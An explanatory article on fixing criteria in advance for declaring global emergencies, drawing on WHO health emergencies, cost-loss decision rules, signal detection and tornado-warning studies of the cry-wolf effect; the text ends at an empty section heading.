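# Setting criteria in advance for declaring a global emergency

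## What an emergency declaration does and why its criteria are fixed beforehand

An emergency declaration is a formal public statement by an authorized body that an emergency exists. Unlike an ordinary warning, it triggers consequences set out in existing rules. The best-known international example is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease that binds almost every state. Other bodies classify famines or warn of asteroid impacts.

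These bodies publish their criteria before any particular crisis. A criterion is a condition that must be met before the body makes its declaration. It may include a threshold, which is the value of some measure, such as a death rate or a probability of impact, at which the condition is met. Or it may be a question that experts answer by judgement. Both kinds of criteria take away some of the body's freedom to decide case by case.

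### What a declaration can do

A declaration can inform the public, coordinate states, unlock legal powers and release money. The Ebola emergency of 2026 involved all four, some much more strongly than others.

WHO declared a global emergency on 17 May 2026 over an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the rare Bundibugyo species of the virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province, plus two confirmed cases in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, and warned that the real outbreak might be much larger. A declaration is also one of several conditions that allow WHO to share what a government has reported to it with other states, which the International Health Regulations otherwise generally prohibit (the amended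 text appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). The most important audience may be governments that would otherwise not be watching. According to Jee, who sat on the committee that advised WHO on COVID-19, one purpose of declaring that emergency in January 2020 was to alarm countries with weak public health systems so that they would prepare (*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, 2020).

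WHO coordinates countries' responses through recommendations. In May 2026 it advised the two affected countries to set up emergency operations centres and screen departing travellers. It advised their neighbours to step up surveillance and secure access to laboratories, and all other countries to keep their borders open. The advice on borders most needs to come from a single body, because a government that closes its border may look prudent at home, but in WHO's view closures push travellers onto unmonitored crossings and hamper the response. States do not have to follow these recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

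A declaration confers modest legal powers. The Director-General must then assess which vaccines, medicines and equipment countries need, publish the assessment and work to remove barriers to fair access. States undertake to help on request, as far as their laws and resources allow. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, interpret these duties as quietly expanding WHO's authority, since an organisation that must assess global supply gains grounds for requesting information about it. They expect more from the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that states had adopted but not yet brought into force when the paper was written. A "pandemic emergency", the higher level of alert within the PHEIC category, would activate the treaty's provisions on research, technology transfer and procurement. National governments can go much further under their own laws, which may permit curfews or the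 seizure of supplies during a state of emergency.

Of a declaration's effects, funding is the least closely tied to it. Three days after the declaration, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that he had approved a further US$3.4 million from a contingency fund, for a total of US$3.9 million (WHO, 2026). A smaller sum had therefore been released earlier, and the new money needed his approval rather than following automatically from the declaration. The larger hope is that donors will respond. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid mobilisation of funding among the strengths of a PHEIC. Zhang and Guo are more doubtful, and point out that declaring mpox a PHEIC did not bring fair access to vaccines. Both can be right, because a declaration gives donors a reason to pay and a date to pay by,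 but does not oblige them to pay.

### Notifications and graded alerts

A notification is a report of an event to an authority or another state. It comes before a declaration and is made by a different party. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that *may* amount to an international emergency. *Global Public Health Security* lists the four questions officials answer to decide this: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it is likely to bring restrictions on trade or travel. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough.

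The bar for notification can be low because a mistaken report does little harm. It goes to WHO, not to the public, and does not automatically lead to recommendations. Many serious events are therefore reported without WHO declaring an emergency. In the same month as the Ebola emergency, passengers and crew on a cruise ship caught a strain of hantavirus that can spread between people. Craig and colleagues count 11 cases and three deaths by 13 May and describe an international response under the regulations. WHO declared no emergency because the virus does not spread efficiently enough to threaten a wide epidemic.

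A graded alert gives a level on a scale, while a declaration is a yes-or-no decision. WHO used both for Ebola in May 2026, when it declared an emergency and rated the risk high nationally and regionally but low globally. A rating can change each week with the evidence, but a declaration changes the legal position on a single day, so there is reason to argue over its timing. That argument became heated after January 2020, when WHO's committee on COVID-19 did not advise a declaration at first, then advised one a week later. Committee members and some governments then asked for an intermediate level. Negotiators considered a traffic-light scheme but instead added a new top level, the pandemic emergency. Zhang and Guo defend that outcome, arguing that a lower tier would not have moved resources, because the obstacle is unwillingness to pay early, and that WHO already circulates bulletins about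 lesser events. Their case is stronger for money than for information, since a scale clearly conveys more than a yes or no.

### Why a body would tie its own hands

Officials with full discretion face pressure both to declare an emergency and to hold off. A declaration reduces trade at once and embarrasses officials if nothing happens, while its benefits arrive later and are hard to see. In June 2019 WHO's emergency committee declined for the third time to call an Ebola outbreak in the Congo an international emergency, although the outbreak had killed more than 1,300 people and had just reached Uganda. According to allAfrica's *WHO Under Pressure Over Ebola Response*, the committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was "really nothing to gain" from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose.

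Institutions that remember keeping silent during one outbreak face the opposite pressure in the next. Craig and colleagues argue that the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, which killed over 11,000 people, left institutions with strong incentives to act early whenever Ebola reappears. In 2026 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an emergency before any committee had met. The two outbreaks differ in important ways, including that the 2026 virus has no approved vaccine, so the contrast cannot establish that incentives rather than facts drove either decision. Still, it makes it hard to be confident that officials relying on discretion alone would respond similarly to similar risks.

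Biases also encourage delay. The World Bank's Development Impact blog lists present bias, which gives too much weight to immediate costs, and status quo bias, which makes inaction the default.

The general argument for binding oneself is older than any of these systems. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by destroying its own options, because others believe a threat or promise when the person making it can no longer back out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) applies a related idea to policy. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but would pay for levees once houses stood there. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the levees. Each of its decisions is sensible at the time, but they lead to an outcome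 it wanted to avoid. In the two-period version, citizens choose x₁ in the first period partly according to the policy π₂ they expect in the second. By the time the government chooses the best π₂, x₁ is already fixed, so it ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁. A rule chosen in advance would account for that effect. The two approaches agree only if expectations do not affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ do not affect how well the outcome serves society, either directly or through later choices. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when its author will want to abandon it later. This problem can arise even when the government is far-sighted and honest.

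The argument applies to those who form expectations about WHO, such as governments deciding whether to report an epidemic and donors deciding whether to set money aside, and not to the epidemic itself. Clarke and Wren-Lewis (2016), in *Solving Commitment Problems in Disaster Risk Finance*, apply it to disaster aid. Donors would like to promise prompt, well-targeted help and leave the rest to the recipients. After a disaster, however, they rescue those who could have insured themselves and hold back to see what other donors will give, while recipients are tempted to exaggerate the damage. The usual remedy is to put the money in place beforehand and set a trigger, which is a criterion that starts a stated action when it is met.

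A published criterion helps even when no funding depends on it. Others can predict roughly when the body will act, write their own plans to match, and check its reasons. In May 2026 WHO set out its evidence under each part of the legal definition of a PHEIC. The statement reported a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, and WHO corrected it after a confirmatory test of that patient came back negative. When WHO refused to declare an emergency in 2019, it said the outbreak did not meet all three parts of the definition, which concern an extraordinary event, a risk of international spread and a possible need for a coordinated response. Aavitsland, however, told the press the reason was that a declaration would not do more good than harm, which is not part of the definition. Because the definition was published, critics could point to this mismatch instead of saying only that they would have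 decided differently.

Evidence that such commitments change behaviour is thin. The best example in *Increasing Commitment*, the Financial Protection Forum's summary of research on disaster finance, is Laura Boudreau's study of FONDEN, Mexico's disaster fund. The federal government approved nearly every application in the fund's early years, but the share it approved later fell significantly, particularly for events where a measured threshold decided which municipalities qualified. The decline is consistent with rules restraining politicians, but requests and approvals still rose in presidential election years, and nobody knows how Mexican governments would have behaved without the fund.

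### The case nobody foresaw

The standard objection to fixed rules is that they fail in events nobody foresaw when writing them. The International Health Regulations had this problem. They covered six diseases in 1969 and only cholera, yellow fever and plague by 1981, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a news release from WHO's regional office for the Americas. Such a list is easy to apply but doesn't cover new diseases. When SARS, a previously unknown respiratory disease, began to spread in late 2002, the list did not require any state to report it. The 2005 revision replaced the list with the four questions.

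Kydland and Prescott's argument does not require rigid rules, since a rule can make the response depend on what the authorities observe. But someone has to specify the relevant observations beforehand, and nobody can do that for a new kind of emergency. One option is to fix the questions and leave the answers to judgement, as the 2005 revision did. Another is to keep a fallback. In their book on disaster planning, as summarised by the Financial Protection Forum, Daniel Clarke and Stefan Dercon argue that pre-agreed rules should decide as much as possible, with a discretionary backup for when the rules fail.

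Both solutions bring back part of the original problem. Allowing judgement lets in the pressures that the criterion was supposed to keep out, and a backup that everybody expects has the same weakness as the levees. Clarke and Wren-Lewis note that it is hard for a donor to promise not to give more than the rule provides when people turn out worse off than expected. The body therefore has to choose how much discretion to leave and where to leave it, depending on which mistakes it most wants to avoid.

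### Counting the mistakes

A false alarm is a warning or declaration that is not followed by the harm it warned of. A missed warning occurs when serious harm happens and no declaration was made in time to help. Weather forecasters have long sorted their forecasts into a two-by-two table, and the American weather agency NOAA calls the cells hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. The invented counts below describe a body that assesses 1,000 situations, 20 of which become emergencies.

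| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 16 (hits) | 48 (false alarms) | 64 |
| **No warning** | 4 (missed warnings) | 932 (correct rejections) | 936 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of assessed situations that are emergencies, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of emergencies for which the body gave a warning, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio have similar names but very different values for the same record. The false alarm rate is the share of *harmless situations* in which the body warned, here 48 of 980, or about 5%. ForecastWatch's *False Alarm Rate* defines it for rain forecasts as false alarms divided by all dry days. The false alarm ratio is the share of *warnings* that proved false, here 48 of 64, or 75%. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2023) handbook gives this formula.

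Specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that only about one warning in four came true. That figure is a false alarm ratio, and the same team published a *Corrigendum* (2009) with both terms in its title.

The gap between 5% and 75% comes from the base rate. Harmless situations outnumber emergencies by 49 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces three false alarms for every hit. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the body in the table is right 94.8% of the time, while a body that never warned anyone would be right 98% of the time.

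In Clarke and Wren-Lewis's model, an agency sometimes reports losses that did not happen and sometimes misses real ones, and donors consider how likely a reported loss is to be real. With the counts above, that probability would be one in four. Donors in the model give less when reports are unreliable, because misdirected aid acts like a tax on the aid that reaches real losses.

Emergencies are harder to sort into the four cells than rainy days. Nobody keeps a full list of the crises that did not happen, so the equivalent of the 932 is usually a guess, and so is the false alarm rate, which depends on it. If a declaration prompts a response that stops an epidemic, the success counts as a false alarm. A high false alarm ratio may also be the right choice. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of fog at airports, where a miss is serious enough to justify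 deliberately forecasting fog too often.

International systems for declaring an emergency differ in who decides, what kind of criterion they use, and what happens as a result. There is no such system for AI.

| Field | Who declares | Kind of criterion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | WHO Director-General, with advice from an expert committee | A legal definition that experts apply by judgement | Temporary recommendations to states and duties on access to health products |
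| Famine | Analysts using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed five-phase scale, with expert review | Numerical thresholds for lack of food, malnutrition and deaths | Public alarm and pressure on donors, without a binding duty to pay |
| Asteroid impacts | International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space institutions | Calculated probability of impact and estimated size | Warning to governments; space agencies consider a response |
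| AI incidents | No internationally agreed body | No agreed test for an international emergency; some laws set conditions for reporting incidents | Notification to a national or regional authority |

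## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Weather forecasters have a simple method for deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid a missed warning. They compare the cost of acting with the harm that acting would prevent, and act when the harm is probable enough to justify the cost. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the idea back at least to a 1922 paper by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. A body that declares emergencies can use the same method, although the inputs are much harder to estimate.

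### The cost-loss rule

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. The probability of the hurricane is p. Evacuation costs C whether or not the hurricane arrives. If it arrives and nobody has left, the loss is L, which can include human suffering if someone is willing to put a number on it.

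Suppose first that evacuation prevents the entire loss. Over many occasions with the same p, staying put costs pL on average and evacuating costs C. The governor should therefore evacuate when C is less than pL, that is, when p > C/L.

Few emergency measures prevent the whole loss. Let r be the fraction that the measure does prevent. Acting now costs C plus the harm that gets through anyway, which averages p(1 − r)L. Not acting still costs pL. Acting is cheaper when

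C + p(1 − r)L < pL

and subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL. The rule becomes:

**act when p > C/(rL)**

The denominator is the part of the loss that action can prevent. Richardson gets the same result from a more general model, in which each combination of action and outcome has its own cost.

Suppose a response costs $2 billion and prevents a quarter of a $400 billion loss, or $100 billion of harm. The threshold is then 2/100, or 2%. At a probability of 1%, doing nothing costs $4 billion on average and responding costs $5 billion ($2 billion for the response and $3 billion in remaining harm). At 2%, both cost $8 billion. At 5%, doing nothing costs $20 billion and responding costs $17 billion. An analyst who assumed that the response would prevent the whole loss would set the threshold at 0.5%, a quarter of the correct value.

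A threshold of 2% is ordinary among people who make such decisions for a living, though it may look reckless. Richardson collects published estimates of C/L: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding whether to load extra fuel, and 0.125 for councils gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather forecasting system, treats 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather.

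These estimates also show that different users need different thresholds. This is a problem for an international body, because it issues one declaration to governments with very different costs. If it publishes its probability estimate with the declaration, governments with cheap measures can act before the others.

### When most alarms are false and acting is still right

The rule requires a probability, but an authority usually has a signal, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths or an alert from a monitoring system. To convert the signal into a probability, the authority needs the base rate. Suppose that 1% of the situations it assesses are emergencies, and that the signal has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 situations, 100 are emergencies, and 90 of these produce the signal. The other 9,900 are harmless, but 495 of them also produce it. Of the 585 situations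 with the signal, 90 are therefore emergencies, or about 15%. Of the 9,415 without it, 10 are emergencies, or about 0.1%.

About 85% of the alarms are false, but the authority should act on every one because the roughly 15% chance that an alarm is real exceeds the 2% threshold. For each real emergency that the signal catches, the authority spends $13 billion responding to 6.5 alarms and prevents $100 billion of harm.

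Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this reasoning to explain why the body's defences often overreact. If an animal uses 100 calories to flee from a noise but would lose 10,000 in a lion attack, it should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. At most 99% of its flights will then be false alarms. Nesse concludes that the share will be 99%, but it also depends on how often the probability is well above the threshold, as Roulston and Smith point out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. In the earlier example, a 2% threshold would allow up to 98% of alarms to be false, but 85% of the signal's alarms are.

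An auditor therefore can't reject a criterion for its false alarm ratio alone. A better test is whether the weakest evidence that sets off an alarm still puts the probability above the threshold. Alarms that are right 15% of the time on average could include a group set off by weak signals that are right only 1% of the time, and the authority would do better to ignore those signals.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the signal. If only 0.1% of situations were emergencies, the same signal would raise the probability to only 1.8%, and the authority should not act on it. If 20% were emergencies, the probability would be about 2.6% even if the signal were absent, and the authority should still act. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, which concerns software for detecting computer break-ins, also makes the point that once costs are considered, the best decision may be to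 ignore an alarm or to respond when there is none.

People tend to overlook the base rate. Matthews (2025), in *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance*, gives the textbook case of a woman with a positive mammogram. Mammography detects around 85% of breast cancers, and many people mistake that figure for the chance that she has cancer. An article in the statistics magazine Significance applies the problem to earthquakes and expresses doubt that any prediction system will ever be reliable enough to justify steps such as an evacuation. But how reliable a warning must be depends on the cost of acting on it. Japan cuts the power to bullet trains when instruments detect an earthquake's first waves, which costs little compared with evacuating a city.

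### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

Evidence comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough to declare an emergency. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals, deals with this choice. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In the paper's invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Any cut-off in that range will miss some diseased eyes or flag some healthy ones, and usually both. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but alarms more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse.

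A graph can show the trade-off, with the false alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. Each possible threshold is a point, and together the points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which climbs steeply from the bottom left and then flattens towards the top right. The signal in the worked example, with its 90% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate, is one point. If the evidence follows bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a stricter threshold on the same curve gives a 73% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and a more lenient one gives a 98% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate.

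| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Missed emergencies per 10,000 situations | False alarms per 10,000 situations | Share of the savings from perfect warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 73% | 1% | 27 | 99 | 71% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 80% |
| Lenient | 98% | 20% | 2 | 1,980 | 58% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 17 more emergencies and adds 396 false alarms, which is worthwhile when a response costs $2 billion and prevents $100 billion of harm. Under the same assumptions, moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one is not worthwhile, because it catches only eight more emergencies and adds 1,485 false alarms.

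Swets and colleagues calculate the best threshold by multiplying the odds against an emergency by the cost of a false alarm, then dividing by the net gain from acting in a real emergency. Here the odds are 99 to 1, a false alarm costs $2 billion, and acting in a real emergency gains $98 billion after paying for the response. The result, 99 × 2/98, is about 2, so the authority should act when the evidence is at least twice as likely to arise in an emergency as in a harmless situation. This is equivalent to the 2% rule, because evidence that strong raises a 1% prior probability to 2%. On the curve above, this threshold gives a hit rate of about 89% and a false alarm rate of about 4%, very close to the middle row.

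The last column of the table uses a measure called relative economic value. A forecast scores zero if it saves nothing beyond the best an authority could do knowing only the base rate, and 100% if it saves as much as perfect forecasts would. Researchers still use the measure to judge new systems, but auditors should read the results with care. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on extreme rain, both try a range of thresholds and report the highest value at each cost-loss ratio. A body that publishes its criterion beforehand can't choose its threshold this way, and the road-icing paper describes this figure as the *potential* value, not what a threshold fixed in advance would have delivered.

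Only better evidence, not a different threshold, can reduce both errors at once. It separates the two distributions further and raises the whole curve. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which six general radiologists judged 118 mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read the same images again with a checklist of features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 8%. In a hospital where 32% of 1,000 referred patients had cancer, that would mean 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms.

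If one warning system has more hits and more false alarms than another, it may be more accurate, or it may just issue warnings more readily. A single hit rate and false-alarm rate for each system are not enough to tell which.

### The price of waiting

Better evidence usually takes time to collect. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method, called sequential testing, for deciding when to stop collecting it. As each new piece of evidence arrives, the authority takes all the evidence so far and divides its probability in an emergency by its probability otherwise. It declares an emergency when this ratio reaches an upper limit, stands down when the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise keeps collecting evidence. If the authority will tolerate missing a fraction β of emergencies and a false alarm rate of α, the limits are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). For β =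 10% and α = 5%, they are 18 and about 0.1.

If one independent report arrives each week, and each is three times more likely in an emergency than otherwise, the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 9 to 27, and the authority declares after three weeks. For the same error rates, Wald's method needs fewer observations on average than a test with a fixed number of observations.

But the basic version assigns the same loss to each observation, whereas in an epidemic the harm from delay keeps growing. If harm doubles every week, those three weeks multiply it by eight. A rule that uses data efficiently can therefore still take long enough to allow disastrous harm.

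A rough calculation shows when to stop waiting. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, and h the harm so far if it is. Suppose a response costs C and halts the growth immediately, and three weeks of data would show for certain whether the emergency is real. Waiting avoids an unnecessary response with probability 1 − p, which saves (1 − p)C on average. But if the emergency is real, the harm grows eightfold in those three weeks, which adds 7h of harm, or 7ph on average. With C at $2 billion and p at 15%, the authority should act at once if h is more than about $1.6 billion. The calculation overstates the value of waiting, since three weeks of real data rarely settle anything for certain.

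Earthquake alerts involve the same choice on a scale of seconds. Sensors can detect that an earthquake has begun but not how strong it will become. According to The Outline's *We still can't predict major earthquakes*, the designers of ShakeAlert, the American West Coast's alert system, must choose between sending more alerts for tremors that will probably stay minor and sending fewer alerts that may arrive only seconds before a major quake.

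Waiting is much easier to defend when the harm isn't growing, or when new evidence will arrive well before it is too late for action to work.

### Why two tiers can beat one

An authority with only one level of declaration must choose between a full response and none. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with several actions of different strength can set two or three thresholds at once.

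The authority in the worked example could also have a cheaper option. For $100 million it can put laboratories on standby, order supplies and send investigators, which alone prevents 5% of the $400 billion loss, or $20 billion. The threshold for these preparations is a probability of 0.1/20, or 0.5%. The full response includes them, costs another $1.9 billion and prevents another $80 billion of harm, so the extra spending is worthwhile above about 2.4%. Between 0.5% and 2.4%, the preparations alone are best. At 1.5%, the average cost, including losses not prevented, is $6 billion for doing nothing, $6.5 billion for the full response and $5.8 billion for the preparations alone.

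The saving looks small, but it leaves out how preparations improve the next decision. Investigators gather better evidence, which raises the ROC curve. Having stocks and staff already in place shortens the delay, and if harm doubles weekly, starting a week sooner halves it. The preparatory tier also removes some of the pressure to declare a full emergency early just to start the response. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), who study volcanic risk around Naples, propose using eruption probabilities and cost-benefit analysis to decide on early preparations as well as evacuations.

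Adding a lower tier is useful only if it triggers a cheap and effective action. If the same $100 million prevented $2 billion of harm instead of $20 billion, the lower tier's threshold would be 5%. The full response would already be justified at that probability, so the lower tier would never be the best choice. Zhang and Guo objected to an intermediate level for WHO on essentially these grounds, because they expected it to move no resources.

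### When nobody knows the costs or the probability

The obvious objection to the example is that it assumes numbers nobody has. Herzog (2016) finds in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision-makers in health care are often unable or unwilling to state how they weigh benefits against harms, or are unaware of the weighting they use.

An authority that can't estimate C or rL can still use the rule, because it depends only on their ratio. The authority can say how many unnecessary responses it would accept to avoid one missed emergency. Richardson suggests finding the ratio by asking a person whether they would rather bear the cost for certain or run, say, a 1 in 50 risk of the full loss. The threshold is the risk at which they can't decide. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), on financial crises, similarly has policymakers state their relative aversion to missed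 crises and false alarms.

Any threshold implies a ratio between the two costs, even if nobody states it, and writing the ratio down lets critics dispute it. Roulston and Smith report that Britain's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings, which seems far too high if acting costs a small fraction of the potential loss, though they suggest that public impatience with false alarms might justify it. In the worked example, a committee that insisted on 50% certainty would be behaving as if the $2 billion response cost $50 billion.

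Rough ranges are often enough to decide whether to act. If the response costs between $1 billion and $4 billion and prevents between $50 billion and $200 billion of harm, the threshold is between 0.5% and 8%. The signal in the example raises the probability to 15%, so the authority should act whatever the true figures are within those ranges. Without the signal, the probability is 0.1%, so the authority should not act.

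The probabilities are harder to estimate than the costs. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, the same signal could imply a 1.8% or a 15% chance of an emergency, and the decision may change. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can check theirs against thousands of past cases and correct them, but nobody has such a record for a new kind of emergency. Writing down the assumptions early at least lets others challenge them. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, set out a rule for evacuating the area around Vesuvius and argue that defining it while the volcano is quiet allows scrutiny beforehand and takes pressure off scientists in the crisis. This is a strong argument for publishing estimates, though publishing a poor estimate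 does not by itself improve it.

### When the response does harm

Evacuations kill some frail patients, travel restrictions destroy livelihoods, and a rushed treatment can injure people who were never ill. The rule still holds if C includes these harms. If they raised the cost of the response in the example from $2 billion to $12 billion, the threshold would rise to 12%, and an alarm with a 15% chance of being real would still justify acting. If they raised it to $20 billion, the threshold would be 20% and the authority should hold off. The calculation should also include any loss of public trust after false alarms.

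Doctors routinely set thresholds this way. The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* discusses patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the substance used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start such patients on blood thinners when the probability of a clot is as low as 5 to 10%. A safer response lowers the threshold further. Swets and colleagues think doctors may have become readier to act on a suspicious mammogram once a less invasive needle biopsy reduced the harm of a false alarm. An authority that wants fewer missed warnings can therefore make its response safer as well as change its criterion.

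A fairer objection is that the cost-loss rule counts a dollar of harm the same no matter who bears it. The people who lose income to a travel restriction may live in a different country from those it protects. A body that considers this unjust has to weight the costs by who bears them or compensate those who lose income.

### When the loss is almost unlimited

The threshold, C/(rL), falls as the loss L grows. If the loss in the example were a thousand times larger, at $400 trillion, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The probability without a signal was about 0.1%, which is 50 times the new threshold, so the authority would have to mount a full response in all 10,000 situations and the criterion would no longer distinguish between them. With an infinite loss, any probability above zero would justify any finite expense. Philosophers call a version of this problem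 Pascal's mugging, after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an astronomical reward in return for the victim's wallet.

The most practical reply is that the rule counts only the harm a response would prevent, and a measure designed for a $400 billion disaster may prevent almost none of the harm from one a thousand times larger. If r fell from 25% to 0.025%, the preventable harm would still be $100 billion and the threshold would still be 2%. But this reply fails when early action could stop the whole catastrophe, as it might for an epidemic caught at the first few cases.

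C also varies. Ten thousand responses would cost $20 trillion and compete for the same laboratories and staff, so each would cost more and achieve less. Drastic measures may also carry a small chance of enormous harm, which the calculation has to include if it includes remote catastrophes from inaction.

The probability itself may also be unreliable. Nobody assessing a new kind of threat can tell a chance of one in 50,000 from one in five million, and the chance that the assessor's reasoning contains a mistake is far greater than either. A body could respond by requiring a minimum strength of evidence before it does the calculation, for instance evidence at least 18 times as likely in an emergency as otherwise, like the signal in the example. It could also cap the loss that it counts, but it would then treat every catastrophe above the cap as equally bad. Either remedy keeps the threshold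 usable, but the cost-loss rule cannot determine the minimum or the cap. A minimum strict enough to screen out imaginary threats will also delay action on a real catastrophe that starts with weak evidence. Inexpensive monitoring and preparation reduce that danger, because a body can justify them at probabilities far too low and uncertain for a full response.

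## Checking whether false alarms and false reassurance weaken later warnings

A false alarm does harm beyond the unnecessary response if it makes people ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. A larger effect raises the threshold that the cost-loss rule recommends, so a body that sets criteria needs at least a rough estimate of the effect's size. Most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, where about three in four warnings are false alarms.

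### Tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for factors such as tornado strength and length of advance warning, it found more deaths in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. A ratio one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Longer advance warning prevented about as many casualties as extra false alarms added. Simmons and Sutter therefore doubted that the National Weather Service could reduce casualties simply by issuing warnings more readily.

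The finding became popular after the deadly tornado season of 2011. The Alabama meteorologist James Spann said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that he had no doubt a high false alarm ratio had killed people that year. But the ratio he meant, almost 80% in Birmingham, was barely above the national average.

Casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) used telephone interviews with 804 people, held within weeks of 17 severe weather events, to compare what they had done with their county's false alarm ratio. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would at the higher ratio. The odds of sheltering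 rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution because they knew of no earlier study that had found such a direct link.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey about tornado warnings. People who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust, so an agency cannot protect its credibility just by warning less often.

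The largest of these surveys, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), questioned more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states online and found no such harm. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act, with the odds rising by about 1% for each percentage point in the ratio they perceived. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them. Their main feelings were relief and gratitude.

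### Why perceived and actual ratios give different answers

People have little idea how often their local warnings are false. Respondents in the southeastern survey estimated the false alarm ratio at 39% on average, but the actual figure for their counties was about 87%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. Trainor and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between the two. The National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning proves false, so people have to judge for themselves, and they disagree about what counts. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, 35% described a warning without good cause, and 7% mentioned siren tests or malfunctions.

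A warning that is right for a region can also look wrong to people on a particular street. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes an extreme storm with waves of up to about 10 metres. Whether a given place floods in such a storm also depends on the tide and the shape of the coast.

Perceptions of false alarms partly reflect trust. In the telephone survey, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever their county's actual false alarm rate. Acting on warnings may also lead people to perceive more false alarms, because someone who goes down to the cellar every time has more chances to notice that nothing happened. This could explain why Lim and colleagues found more action among people who perceived more false alarms.

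The actual ratio is also a flawed measure. The counties in the southeastern survey had only about 12 or 13 warnings each over five years. If every county had the same underlying ratio of 87%, chance alone would still produce a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points between their records. The observed standard deviation was about 15 points, so much of the variation was probably noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Counties also differ in wealth, housing and exposure to storms, and any of these could produce a false link between the ratio and behaviour. Together, the tornado studies make a modest cry-wolf effect likely, but they can't establish its size.

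### Experiments

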